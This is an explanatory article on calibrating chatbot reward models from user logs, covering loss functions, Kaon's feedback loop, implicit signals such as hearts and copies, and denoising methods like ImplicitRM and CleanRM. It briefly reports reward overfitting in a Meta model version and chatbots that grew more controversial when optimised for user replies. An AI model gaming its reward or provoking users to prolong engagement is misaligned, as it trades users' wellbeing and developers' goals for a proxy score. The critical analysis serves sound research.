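# Calibrating reward models from user logs: denoising, horizon labels, live tests and backfill

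## What a reward model learned from user logs is, and the steps of the loop

A reward model is a program that reads a conversation and a possible next reply and returns a score, which should be higher for better replies. Companies use reward models to train chatbots because a program can score millions of replies without a person reading them. They usually build these models by paying people to judge replies and training the program to imitate those judgements. Some companies now build them from their own product logs, which record what users did after each reply, such as sending a heart, copying the text, asking for another version, or closing the app and not coming back.

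A company uses a reward model learned from user logs to develop the next version of its chatbot. People use that version, the company trains the next reward model on the logs of what they did, and the loop repeats. Most companies don't publish the details. The best public accounts come from Meta, whose researchers have described two production systems, and from Kaon AI, a start-up whose main product is an app for interactive fiction.

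### The policy, the annotators and the two losses

Researchers call the language model being trained the policy. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a number for each, and shifts towards the actions that earn high numbers. The policy is the rule the system uses to pick an action in a given situation. For a chatbot, the situation is the conversation so far and the action is a reply. A chess program can get its number from the result of the game, but a chat has no comparable result, so the number has to come from another source.

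In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), paid annotators follow written guidelines to compare two replies to the same message and mark the better one. Engineers train a reward model to predict those marks, and an optimisation algorithm then adjusts the policy so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The annotators see only a sample of replies, and the reward model extends their judgement to everything else the policy might write. Its scores are guesses when a reply is unlike any the annotators saw.

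Training a reward model means adjusting its parameters to lower a loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the known answers. Meta's systems use two losses, both based on the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

The pairwise loss suits comparisons. It rests on a 1952 model by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, a paper on Meta's AI characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, give it in this form:

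loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The two r's are the scores of the reply the annotator chose and the reply the annotator rejected, and the logarithm is the natural one. If the scores are 1.2 and 0.2, the difference is 1, so the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of σ(1) ≈ 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31, and training would correct the model more strongly. A single score has no meaning by itself because the loss depends only on the difference between the two. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.2.

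Logs seldom contain such pairs. A typical entry has one reply, one user, and an action that either happened or did not. Binary cross-entropy handles this case:

loss = −[s · log σ(u) + (1 − s) · log(1 − σ(u))]

Here s is 1 if the user acted and 0 if not, u is the model's raw score, and σ(u) is the predicted probability of the action. For example, if the action is sending a heart and the raw score is −2, the predicted probability is 0.12. The loss is then 0.13 if the user sends no heart and 2.13 if they send one. Over many examples, the average loss is lowest when the predicted probability for each kind of reply equals the fraction of such replies that received a heart in the training data. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model for the Meta AI chatbot this way. Their model, P[Love], takes up to ten turns of conversation as input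 and estimates the probability that the latest reply will receive a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction.

### Why companies turn to their users

Annotation is slow and expensive, and *ARF-RLHF* (Zhang, 2026) adds that a choice between two replies is too coarse to capture how people differ. Users produce evidence of their preferences for free by using the product. Some of it is explicit feedback, which is a judgement given on purpose, such as a thumbs-up. Far more comes from implicit signals, which are behaviour that a company reads as evidence of preference, such as continuing the conversation. Kaon AI's *Offline Evaluation Is Dead* (Wang, 30 January 2026) reports that the company collects hundreds of millions of implicit labels a day.

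Han and colleagues stress a different problem, which more money for annotation would not solve. Annotators apply guidelines that researchers wrote, while users have their own goals, contexts and values. An annotator can judge which reply in a stranger's conversation is better written, but cannot show whether the stranger would have opened the app the next morning. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, trains on live behaviour for a similar reason. According to the tutorial site Daily Dose of DS, Cursor found it easy to simulate the computer its assistant works on but hard to simulate the person overseeing it. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* goes further and argues that continual improvement requires learning from natural conversations.

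Meta has used user signals more cautiously. Nie and colleagues kept annotators' comparisons as their main source of reward because user signals stayed noisy even after heavy filtering, while they could control the quality and make-up of annotated data. They tried five user signals and kept two, a thumbs-up and whether the user continued within ten minutes, which they used only to select training examples. Han and colleagues used P[Love] more directly in training, but gave it a weight of 0.1 or 0.3, beside 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, both of which came from annotators. Even Kaon, which considers offline evaluation (testing without live users) irrelevant for large consumer products, concedes that below about 50,000 daily users the signals are too sparse and human judges may work better.

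Learning from user logs is older than chatbots. Search engines and recommender systems have long used clicks and viewing time as evidence of what people want, because hardly anyone fills in a rating. Han and colleagues cite the recommenders of YouTube and Facebook as forerunners of their work. However, according to *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, a recommender observes actual satisfaction for only a tiny fraction of interactions, and surveys that ask people directly add information that engagement data lack. The chatbot company Chai Research used a reward model in live conversation by generating several replies to each message and sending the one with the highest score. It judged success by the share of new users who still sent a message on day 30. Kaon's chief executive, Jay Dang, points out in PYMNTS's *Kaon Uses AI to Build a Different Video Story for Every Viewer* that a recommender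 cannot help a user whose ideal content nobody has made, while a generative system can make it. But a generative policy can also write kinds of replies that no user has ever reacted to, and the logs contain no evidence about those.

### Kaon's seven steps

Kaon AI's *From Single-Turn RLHF to Temporal Preference Learning* describes the whole loop. The post is undated but probably from 2026, like the company's other research posts. Dang, Alex Xi and Lifan Wang lead Kaon. Its app, Emochi, is free and makes money from advertising. According to GamesBeat's *Kaon AI raises $60M for GenAI entertainment*, Emochi has more than two million daily users, who spend an average of 150 minutes a day in it.

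Kaon argues that RLHF rewards the better single reply, while people in long role-play and fiction decide whether to come back based on the whole conversation. The company reports that adding time-based signals to the reward raised messages sent by 22.7% and the share of new users active on day seven by 14.6%. It gives margins of error for these figures but no sample size, test length or description of the model it compared against. It also puts its daily users at "tens of millions", several times GamesBeat's number, while *Online Autoresearch*, by Kaon's Alex Xi and colleagues, gives only "millions". The post is therefore more useful as a description of how such a loop runs than as evidence of how well it works.

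The loop has seven steps, and the last leads back to the first.

1. Logs. The app records each conversation together with what the user did after every reply, and when. The output is a very long table with one row per reply, and in most rows the user gave no deliberate judgement at all.

2. Denoising. Filters take in these rows and remove or down-weight events that have no bearing on the quality of the reply, such as an app left open in the background. In the cleaned data that comes out, a user who said goodbye and left no longer counts as dissatisfied.

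3. Horizon labels. Engineers take the cleaned signals and attach to each the time window over which they observed its effect. The resulting examples can hold opposite verdicts on the same reply: in Kaon's sample record, reply A wins at once, but reply B wins five turns later and over the session as a whole.

4. Reward model. The labelled examples go into training. Out comes a model that can score any reply in its context, whether or not a user has ever seen it.

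5. Policy iteration. The current policy writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser shifts the policy towards the high scores. The output is a candidate for release.

6. Online A/B test. The company assigns users at random to the current policy or the candidate and compares what the two groups do. The test yields a lift, the relative change in a metric such as retention, which is the share of users who are active again after a stated number of days.

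7. Backfill. Test results and late outcomes, such as a return a week later, go in. Corrected training data and a recalibrated reward model come out, although Kaon names this step without explaining how it carries it out.

Kaon runs these steps continuously because a signal that was informative under one policy may mean something else under the next. It rolls back any new policy that makes conversations longer while retention falls.

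Meta arranges the loop differently. Its characters went through 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025. After each public release, Nie and colleagues sampled new conversations, had annotators compare replies, trained new reward models, updated the policy, checked the candidates offline and ran a seven-day A/B test. Their closest equivalent to horizon labels is fixed windows, such as the ten minutes a user has to continue the conversation.

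Xi and colleagues describe a second loop at Kaon without a reward model. They filtered old conversations, fine-tuned a model on them directly, put it into the app and let users choose between its reply and another model's. Seven such experiments in two days raised the share of choices the fine-tuned model won from 56.0% to 60.1%. A company can therefore learn from its users without a reward model if it is willing to test every candidate model on them. Reinforcement learning, however, needs a score for each reply the policy tries during training. Users could never judge that many, so a reward model has to score the replies instead.

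### Three meanings of calibration

Kaon calls its reward model "a continuously calibrated system". "Calibrated" covers three properties here, and a reward model can have one without the others.

Probability calibration means that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about two in a hundred of the replies to which a calibrated model gives a 2% chance of a heart receive one. Users send hearts to roughly 0.1% of Meta AI's messages, too few to train on comfortably, so Han and colleagues raised the share to 10% in the training data for P[Love]. A model that fits those data will, on average, overstate the chance of a heart about a hundredfold in live use. The standard correction multiplies the predicted odds by the ratio of the real odds to the training odds, here about 0.009. An output of 10% then becomes 0.1%, and an output of 50% becomes 0.9%. The correction leaves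 the order of replies unchanged, so a company that only ranks replies doesn't need it.

Comparability means that a score has the same meaning for different prompts and different versions of a model. The pairwise loss does not guarantee this, because it depends only on differences between scores. A model could score every reply to a sad message near 3 and every reply to a maths question near −1 even if the first set were no better, and retraining can shift both levels. Binary cross-entropy fixes the scale, but the prompt still affects the score. Hearts are more common in emotional conversations and at their end, so a mediocre answer to a grateful user may outscore an excellent answer to a dull question. Han and colleagues get round this by scoring every candidate policy on the same 10,000 prompts. Kaon faces a related problem in its live ranking of models, which it computes from users' choices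 in much the same way as Elo ratings in chess. It keeps a stable set of reference models in the pool so that the scale does not drift as other models are added and removed.

Launch prediction means that a difference in score between two policies forecasts the difference in what users do. This property matters most to a company about to release something. Live tests take time, and most do not end in a release. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* reports that only about 12% of the company's A/B tests end in a positive result that it ships. For P[Love], Han and colleagues compared average scores with live changes in the rate of hearts over ten versions of the chatbot and found a correlation of 0.95, which is strong evidence that higher scores went with more hearts. Meta withheld the numbers on the axes, so the result does not show how many more hearts a given gain in score would bring.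 Also, none of the ten versions had been trained directly to raise the rate of hearts.

Training a model directly against a score is a harder test, and the twelfth version of Meta's characters failed it. The reward model, in this case trained on annotators' comparisons, scored the new version's replies above its predecessor's on 70.7% of prompts from user traffic, while successful versions had win rates between 50% and 65%. In the live test, engagement breadth, which reflects how many people used the characters and how regularly, rose by 0.05%, but engagement depth, the amount of use among those users, fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that the policy had overfitted to the reward model, and now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning.

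## What the logs record and what each signal measures

A chatbot's log records what people did, and the company has to infer what they thought of the reply. The inference is uncertain because each action also depends on the user's habits, the task and the app's design. Nie and colleagues tried five signals at Meta. They treated continuing the conversation within ten minutes, a heart and a thumbs-up as signs of a good reply, and a thumbs-down and a written comment as signs of a bad one. Other researchers use copying, regenerating, reading time, the wording of the next message, and whether the user comes back.

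### Thumbs, hearts and copies

Users rarely rate responses with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant over nine weeks. The developers rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, probably because they had no reason to interrupt their work.

The ratings also depend on when and where people give them. Nie and colleagues found that users skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so a model trained on thumbs learns to prefer long answers over useful questions. The ratio of positive to negative ratings also differs between types of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model can therefore predict thumbs fairly well from the type of conversation alone. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*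 (2026) found that users' evaluations of language models reflected what they expected more than how the models performed. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) also found above-average thumbs-up rates in conversations with Anthropic's Claude that risked distorting users' beliefs, values or actions.

Hearts are rarer still, at about one in a thousand messages on Meta AI, where users have to press and hold a message to send one. Han and colleagues found them mostly in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. Users also send hearts for factual answers they believe to be correct, so a heart on a factual answer is weak evidence that the answer is correct.

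Copying looks more practical, since people copy text they intend to use. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) treats a copy as the joint result of two things:

Y = Y\* · T

The log records only Y, which is 1 if the user copied the reply. It does not record Y\*, which is 1 if the user likes the reply, or T, which is 1 if the user acts on it. A missing copy can mean that the user disliked the reply, or that they liked it but only read it. Suppose 80% of users like a drafted email and 80% like the answer to a trivia question. If 60% of satisfied users copy the email and 5% copy the trivia answer, the copy rates are 48% and 4%, although the replies are equally well liked. The 60% and 5% are action propensities, the probabilities that a user acts on a reply they like, and anyone comparing the two replies has to estimate them. The copy rates above leave out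 users who copy a reply they dislike, such as a programmer showing a colleague faulty code.

### Continuing, regenerating and reading

Every reply gets a value for continuation, because the user either writes again within ten minutes or does not. However, people also continue when the reply has failed. In Nam and colleagues' data, conversations with negative sentiment lasted about 10 turns on average, against 6 for positive and 4 for neutral ones. *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (2025) likewise found that satisfaction with troubleshooting fell as conversations became longer and more repetitive. In role-play, a long conversation is more likely to be what the user came for, so continuation can indicate satisfaction in one part of an app and dissatisfaction in another. The ten-minute cutoff also counts a user who answers after fifteen minutes as having left.

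A chatbot can also keep people talking by provoking them. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) compared chatbots optimised for different signals. Annotators preferred several of these to the baseline, but those optimised for the signals closest to conversation length tended to produce more controversial or unfriendly messages. Optimising for whether the user replied produced the most controversial messages. Nie and colleagues kept this signal anyway, partly because in a small study its predictions agreed well with those of the reward model trained on annotators' comparisons.

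A user who regenerates a reply, or asks for another version of it, may be unhappy with the first one, but may also want a second poem to choose from or another direction for a story. The nearest equivalent in plain text is sending the same request again. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* used GPT-4o to classify the messages in WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations, and found that 4.8% repeated a request without adding anything. Regeneration gives the log two replies to the same context, similar to the pairs that annotators compare. But the last version is usually the preferred one, because people stop regenerating when they are satisfied.

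Reading time needs no action from the user, and apps measure it in several ways. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026), a study of AI summaries in search engines, logged how long and how often each summary was on screen, along with the user's clicks and next query. *SkillChain* (2026), on a shopping assistant, combines the share of sessions in which the user scrolls to the end of the reply with the average number of seconds spent on the page. Time on the page helps distinguish careful reading from fast scrolling, but it doesn't show whether the user was interested, confused or away from the screen.

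Measuring attention better may help a lot in predicting preferences. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), reward models given only the query and two replies predicted the user's preference with an accuracy of about 0.55, barely better than guessing, whatever their size. When the researchers added gaze and mouse data, their model relied on these far more than on the length of the reply, which is often the most important feature in standard reward models. An ordinary chat app has no eye tracker, so it has to use time on screen instead.

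### The wording of the next message

People often react to a reply in their next message. Nam and colleagues had a language model rate each of these messages on a five-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive. The model labelled about 7% of all turns negative and 1% positive, which together is over 13 times the number of turns with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. At first it misclassified pasted error messages as anger, so the researchers added a step to extract the words the developer had written. In a sample that two people also labelled, the model's labels matched theirs 75% of the time.

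*Improving Large Language Model Responses Using Implicit Feedback from Conversational Refinement Metrics* (Chugh, Mone and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simpler rule. A message that tries to repair the last reply counts against that reply, and a message that moves on to a related request counts for it. But people often repair their own requests. Someone who asks for a chart and then for labels on its axes may have thought of the labels only after seeing the chart.

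Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, examined when people give feedback in this form and whether it helps training. They used WildChat and LMSYS, a collection from a site where people compare anonymous models. In just over 100 conversations, they hand-labelled every user message after the first as praise, no feedback, or one of four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and correcting it, or asking for missing information.

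Feedback appeared in 43 of 74 second messages in LMSYS and 30 of 34 in WildChat. From the fifth message on, it appeared in 109 of 111. Most of the feedback was negative. These shares are probably too high for ordinary traffic, since the LMSYS conversations came from an earlier dataset of messages that contained feedback. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* counted 26.5% of WildChat messages as new attempts with feedback, but the share rose to 83% after the fifth turn. Complaints are common in long conversations partly because people who got what they wanted have already left.

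A company would need a program to find this feedback, and GPT-4o-mini, which Liu and colleagues tested, did poorly on whole conversations. It missed almost two thirds of the messages with feedback, and about four in ten of the messages it flagged contained no feedback. Praise was also a problem because the prompts that led to it were slightly more toxic than random ones and, in LMSYS, of the lowest quality. Many came from users who were trying to get round the model's safety rules and praised it when it complied.

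The training results were mixed. Liu and colleagues first trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, towards replies that users praised and away from those they criticised. This lowered Vicuna's score on WildBench, a set of long and difficult user requests, from 26.0 to 21.3 with LMSYS data and to 24.3 with WildChat data. They then had the stronger GPT-4o-mini write new replies to the prompts whose original replies were criticised, with or without seeing the complaint, and trained the small models on those. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, Vicuna scored 6.09 before training, 6.38 after training on WildChat replies written without the complaint, and 6.86 after training on those written with it. Including the complaint helped in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench but hurt in all four on WildBench, where Vicuna's score fell from 28.0 to 23.4. WildBench requests spell out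 what the user wants, and Liu and colleagues suspect that training a model to guess unspoken wishes makes it follow explicit instructions less closely. An earlier abstract of the work, *Implicit User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, also reports that how useful feedback is depends largely on the quality of the user's first prompt.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the evaluation instead. They inserted errors into good replies and asked models to improve the replies. A small model fixed 77.9% of the errors with feedback and 42.7% without it, while a large model fixed 95.6% with feedback and 86.3% without it. When only the large model's revision with feedback had fixed the error, a strong language model acting as judge preferred that revision only 54.6% of the time. Language models also scored both of Liu and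 colleagues' benchmarks, so those scores may understate what feedback contributed.

The two results are compatible, because repairing one reply is easier than learning a rule that holds for other users. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' filter classified only 47.9% of the feedback in real conversations as relevant to everyone who might ask the same question. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has given useful feedback, but a model that learned to make all pasta vegan would be worse. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* had more success with WildChat feedback after giving the model a summary of each user's preferences and discarding rewrites that scored below the original reply.

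### Returning, and how Meta chose the heart

Most companies care more about whether a user returns than about any single reaction, and logs eventually show this for every user. But a return reflects the user's whole experience of the product, as well as notifications, holidays and competing apps. Nam and colleagues compared developers' average sentiment over four weeks with whether they used the assistant in the next four. The correlation was 0.15, so sentiment accounted for about 2% of the variation in returning. Han and colleagues warn that retention is much harder to model than a reaction because it is so far removed from any one reply.

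They therefore looked for a quick signal that correlates with retention. The signal had to be common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and correlated with long-term satisfaction. They concede that the choice often begins with "vibes". To test the third criterion, they ran a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an outcome change with each of several factors. The outcome was whether a new Meta AI user was active between days 8 and 14 after first using it. The factors were the user's first-day ratios of hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down, with controls that included the numbers of prompts and image requests that day.

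| First-day signal | Odds ratio for a rise of 10 percentage points |
|---|---|
| Heart | 1.08 |
| Thumbs-up | 1.05 |
| Thumbs-down | 0.93 |

The odds are the probability of staying divided by the probability of leaving. If 20% of users stay, the odds are 0.25. Multiplying those odds by 1.08 gives 0.27, which is a retention rate of 21.3%. All three results were statistically significant, and Han and colleagues chose the heart because it had the strongest positive link.

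The regression compares different people, so it does not show that causing more hearts would cause more people to stay. A lonely user who enjoys talking to a chatbot may send hearts on the first day and return the next week for the same reason. A cheerful person may send hearts to everything. Controlling for the number of prompts and image requests removes some of these differences, but does not account for loneliness, temperament or the need that brought the user to the app. The link between hearts and retention may also stop holding once a company acts on it, because a policy can earn hearts in ways unrelated to why the original users stayed.

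The size of the effect is another reason for caution. Ten percentage points is a hundred times the average rate of hearts, which is 0.1%. If the heart ratio is the share of replies that received a heart, doubling that average to 0.2% would multiply the odds of retention by only about 1.0008, even if the whole link were causal. This would raise a retention of 20% to 20.01%. The regression supports using hearts as a sign of which users are satisfied, but gives little reason to expect more hearts to raise retention noticeably.

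### What a log row must hold

A reaction is useful for training only if someone can reconstruct what caused it. Each log row covers one reply and needs at least the following.

| Field | Why later steps need it |
|---|---|
| Full context | The reward model has to see what the user saw, plus any hidden instructions that shaped the reply. |
| Reply and exposure | A user cannot react to a reply that never appeared on the screen. |
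| Policy version | Engineers need to know which model produced the reply, because reactions to an old model may not hold for a new one. |
| Sampling settings | The same model writes different replies at different settings for randomness. |
| Experiment arm | Analysts compare the groups to which the company assigned users at random. |
| Timestamps | A ten-minute window needs the time of the reply and of the next message. |
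| User identifier | Without a stable code for each user, the log cannot show who returned. |
| Window status | Training code has to distinguish "did not happen" from "has not happened yet". |

Meta's papers use several of these fields. Nie and colleagues' reward models take as input the system prompt (the hidden instructions to the model), the character's description and the conversation so far. Their reinforcement learning corrects for differences between the model that generated a reply and the model in training, which requires the probability each model assigns to the reply. In live tests, the researchers log exposure to decide which users to include in the analysis.

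The window status, which records whether a label's observation window has closed, is the easiest field to overlook. Suppose the chatbot sends a reply on Monday at 21:00 and the user answers at 21:06. The label for continuing within ten minutes is then final. The label for being active on day seven is still censored on Wednesday, because its window is open. If the database stores a zero for it, the reward model is trained as if recent replies drove users away. The newest policy wrote most of those replies, so the error would lower its scores the most.

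### Filtering and sampling the traffic

Meta cannot use all its traffic for training, and much of it is private or unsafe. Nie and colleagues reduce it in three phases.

First, automatic checks screen for personal identifiers and unsafe content, so that neither annotators nor training code receive material that could identify someone. This filter probably also changes the mix of conversations, because people mention names and places most when they talk about their own lives. Hearts are common in such conversations.

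The second phase removes near-duplicates. A model turns each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The system groups the prompts by embedding and drops those whose embeddings are too close together, so that many versions of "hi, how are you?" don't crowd out rarer requests.

The third phase adjusts the proportions. At least 10% of the samples must be first turns, because first impressions matter, and no character may supply more than 3% of the conversations. Nie and colleagues also balance or monitor language, region, the user's purpose, conversation length, and prompt quality and difficulty.

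Han and colleagues filtered much less. Users rarely send a heart when the chatbot refuses a request, even if it was right to refuse, so a model trained on hearts gives proper refusals lower scores. Removing unsafe examples with a small classifier barely helped. Han and colleagues kept the hostile conversations in the data and used a separate reward model for safety.

The cap on each character changes the frequencies that a reward model learns, as do the extra hearts in the training data for P[Love]. If a character accounts for 15% of conversations and the cap cuts it to 3%, each remaining conversation has to count five times to restore the original share. The log therefore also needs a sampling weight field so that engineers can correct for this.

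## Removing noise: silence, natural endings and misleading context

After filtering its traffic, a company denoises what remains by deciding how much each action, or lack of action, reveals about the reply. Some noise is random, such as a finger slipping onto the wrong button, and averages out over enough data. Systematic noise does more harm. If people rarely react to a certain kind of reply however good it is, the reward model learns to score those replies low, and more data reinforces the error.

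### Silence

Most replies get no reaction. Counting silence as dislike penalises replies that people like but seldom copy, such as trivia answers. Leaving out replies with no reaction doesn't work either, because the remaining examples are all positive and a model could fit them by giving every reply a high score.

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* proposes ImplicitRM, a method that estimates how likely it is that a silent user liked the reply. It starts from the equation Y = Y\* · T, which gives four groups.

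| Group | Likes the reply (Y\*) | Would act (T) | Copy in the log (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Negative and active | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Positive and passive | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative and passive | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A user in the "negative and active" group would have copied a good reply but did not like this one. Only the "positive and active" group produces copies, so a copy identifies its group with certainty. A silent row could belong to any of the other three. ImplicitRM divides it among them using two estimates: p, the probability that the user likes the reply, and t, the action propensity. By Bayes' rule, the probabilities after silence are:

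- positive and passive: p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)
- negative and active: (1 − p)t / (1 − pt)
- negative and passive: (1 − p)(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

The denominator, 1 − pt, is the probability of silence. If a reply has p = 0.6, the user did not copy it, and t is 0.1, the probability that the user liked it anyway is 0.54/0.94, or about 0.57. This is barely below 0.6 because people seldom copy such replies, so silence is weak evidence. If t is 0.9, the probability falls to 0.06/0.46, or about 0.13.

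A company knows neither p nor t in advance, so ImplicitRM learns both. A language model with fixed parameters turns each prompt and reply into a list of numbers. Two small neural networks read that list, and one estimates p while the other estimates t. Training then repeats three steps:

1. The networks estimate p and t for a batch of logged replies.
2. The formulas divide each silent row among the three groups.
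3. Each network moves towards a target based on those groups. The target for p is the total probability of the two positive groups, and the target for t is the total probability of the two active groups.

In the example with t = 0.1, the silent row has a target of 0.57 for p, whereas the simple method would use 0. The training code holds the targets fixed during each update so that the networks cannot reduce their loss by shifting them. After training, the network that estimates p becomes the reward model.

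The researchers tested ImplicitRM on three public datasets of rated replies: HelpSteer (helpfulness ratings), UltraFeedback (overall scores from GPT-4) and PKU-SafeRLHF (harmfulness ratings). They converted each rating to "liked" or "disliked", hid part of this information to imitate a log, and measured how well the reward model predicted the true labels on new examples. They used R², the share of the variation in the true labels that the predictions explain. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average.

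| Dataset | Silence counted as dislike | Best competing method | ImplicitRM | ImplicitRM with one part removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.22 or 0.24 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.39 or 0.45 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.65 or 0.68 |

Most of the improvement comes from not counting silence as dislike, which several older methods also do. The researchers also used the reward models to train a small chatbot and tested it on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. The chatbot responded safely 84% of the time when trained with the simple reward model, 91% with the best competing one and 93% with ImplicitRM.

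The last column of the table is harder to interpret. In one version, the researchers ruled out the possibility that a silent user liked the reply. In the other, they stopped the method from learning t. The first change makes the targets for p identical to those of the simple method, so that version's R² on HelpSteer should have dropped to about 0.12. Neither version scored below 0.22, and the paper does not explain why.

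### Whether logs can separate liking from acting

The paper describes ImplicitRM's loss as unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the loss computed from every user's true preference. The proof assumes that the group probabilities are correct, but those probabilities depend on p, which training is supposed to find. The theorem therefore shows that correct estimates would give the correct loss, not that training will produce those estimates.

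A more basic problem is that the log shows only how often people copy a kind of reply, which under the paper's assumptions is p times t. A copy rate of 6% could mean that 60% of users like the reply and 10% of those copy it (p = 0.6, t = 0.1), or that 10% like it and 60% of those copy it (p = 0.1, t = 0.6). Training does not resolve this. In the first case, 6% of rows have a target of 1 and 94% have a target of about 0.57, which averages 0.6, so p stays at 0.6. In the second case, the targets average 0.1, so p stays at 0.1. The formulas are also symmetric in p and t, so the two networks could swap roles and fit the log just as well.

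Something other than the copy rate has to break the tie, perhaps the networks' starting values or the underlying language model. In the main experiments, that model was an existing reward model, so it already carried information about quality. The method also assumes that, for a given reply, liking it and acting on it are independent, which is doubtful because a delighted user is probably more likely to copy a reply than a mildly satisfied one.

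The experiments do not show whether ImplicitRM can correct for unequal propensities. The datasets contain no user behaviour, so the researchers had to simulate it. They let simulated users act on every liked reply and half of the disliked ones, then hid some of the resulting positive labels at random. Every liked reply therefore had the same chance of a visible reaction, but the emails and trivia answers that motivate the method have very different chances. Older methods for learning from positive and unlabelled examples usually assume equal chances, so it is encouraging that ImplicitRM beat them under conditions that suited them.

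### A few clean labels

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on ImplicitRM, accept in *CleanRM* that it is generally impossible to tell how noisy feedback is from that feedback alone. Their method therefore requires a small set of examples with reliable labels, which made up 5% of the training data in their experiments. Unlike ImplicitRM, it also allows for users who copy a reply they dislike.

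CleanRM estimates two error rates for each reply, the probability μ that a liked reply is logged as 0 and the probability ν that a disliked reply is logged as 1. ImplicitRM corresponds to the special case where ν = 0 and μ = 1 − t.

With these rates, a logged signal s becomes a corrected label:

corrected label = (s − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

If μ is 0.4 and ν is 0.1, a logged 1 becomes 1.8 and a logged 0 becomes −0.2. These values are odd for single replies, but they average to the right score for each group. Among liked replies, 60% have a logged 1, so the average is 0.6 × 1.8 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 1. Among disliked replies, 10% have a logged 1, so the average is 0.1 × 1.8 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.

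CleanRM finds the rates using optimal transport, a method for calculating how to turn one collection of points into another with the least total movement. Each point is a reply with its label, and the distance between a noisy example and a clean one increases with the difference in their texts' meaning and in their labels. A neural network adjusts μ and ν to minimize the total distance between matched examples. For example, if people like most clarifying questions in the clean set but the log has few thumbs-up for them, the network can reduce the total distance by raising μ for clarifying questions.

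The reward model then trains on a corrected loss. For a logged 1, the loss is:

[(1 − ν) · (loss if liked) − μ · (loss if disliked)] / (1 − μ − ν)

The formula for a logged 0 swaps the two losses and the two rates. In the example, a logged 1 counts as 1.8 likes minus 0.8 dislikes, and a logged 0 counts as 1.2 dislikes minus 0.2 likes. Averaged over many liked replies, the dislike terms cancel out, leaving only the loss for the true label.

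Pan and colleagues used the same three datasets but flipped some labels in both directions, with a different probability for each reply. CleanRM raised R² from −0.19 to 0.34 on HelpSteer, from 0.38 to 0.48 on UltraFeedback and from 0.65 to 0.80 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The negative value means the uncorrected model did worse than always predicting the average. The best competing method, which also used clean labels, reached 0.29, 0.47 and 0.77. When the researchers replaced the separate rates for each reply with one overall rate, R² on HelpSteer fell to 0.10. These figures can't be compared with ImplicitRM's because the simulated noise was different.

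Silence in real logs is harder to correct for than the noise in these tests. Pan and colleagues flipped at most 20% of labels when they varied the noise. If only 5% of satisfied users copy a trivia answer, μ is 0.95. If ν is also zero, the formula counts each copy as 20 likes minus 19 dislikes, so a few copies could strongly affect training. The problem would be far worse for rarer signals such as hearts.

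The clean labels are also hard to get. Pan and colleagues suggest expert checks or repeated annotation, but an expert cannot know whether a user was satisfied. Asking a random sample of users would be more accurate, though people who answer may differ from those who don't. ImplicitRM needs only logs to run, but a company would probably still have to ask some silent users whether they liked the reply to check its estimates.

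An experiment at Meta suggests that clean labels are especially valuable for testing. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge the same pairs of replies, then trained one reward model only on pairs where all three agreed and another on a randomly chosen annotator's verdict for every pair. On a test set of unanimous verdicts, both models were right about 71% of the time, up from 67% before training. On a test set of single verdicts, training barely seemed to help, with accuracy at 59% before and 59% and 60% after. Noisy labels did little harm in training but hid the improvement in testing. However, disagreement between annotators is closer to random noise than a user's silence is, so the result does not mean that a company can leave its logs uncorrected.

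### Finding noise by its loss

This problem arose in recommender systems before it did in chatbots, and researchers looked for ways to spot noisy examples without collecting more labels. In *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Recommendation*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020) studied clicks and purchases that people seemed to regret, such as clicks on news articles they left within ten seconds and purchases of books they rated below 3 out of 5. In the news data, 59% of clicks were of this kind. A recommender trained on all clicks placed 31% of the articles that users went on to read properly among its top 20 suggestions, compared with 40% for one trained without these clicks.

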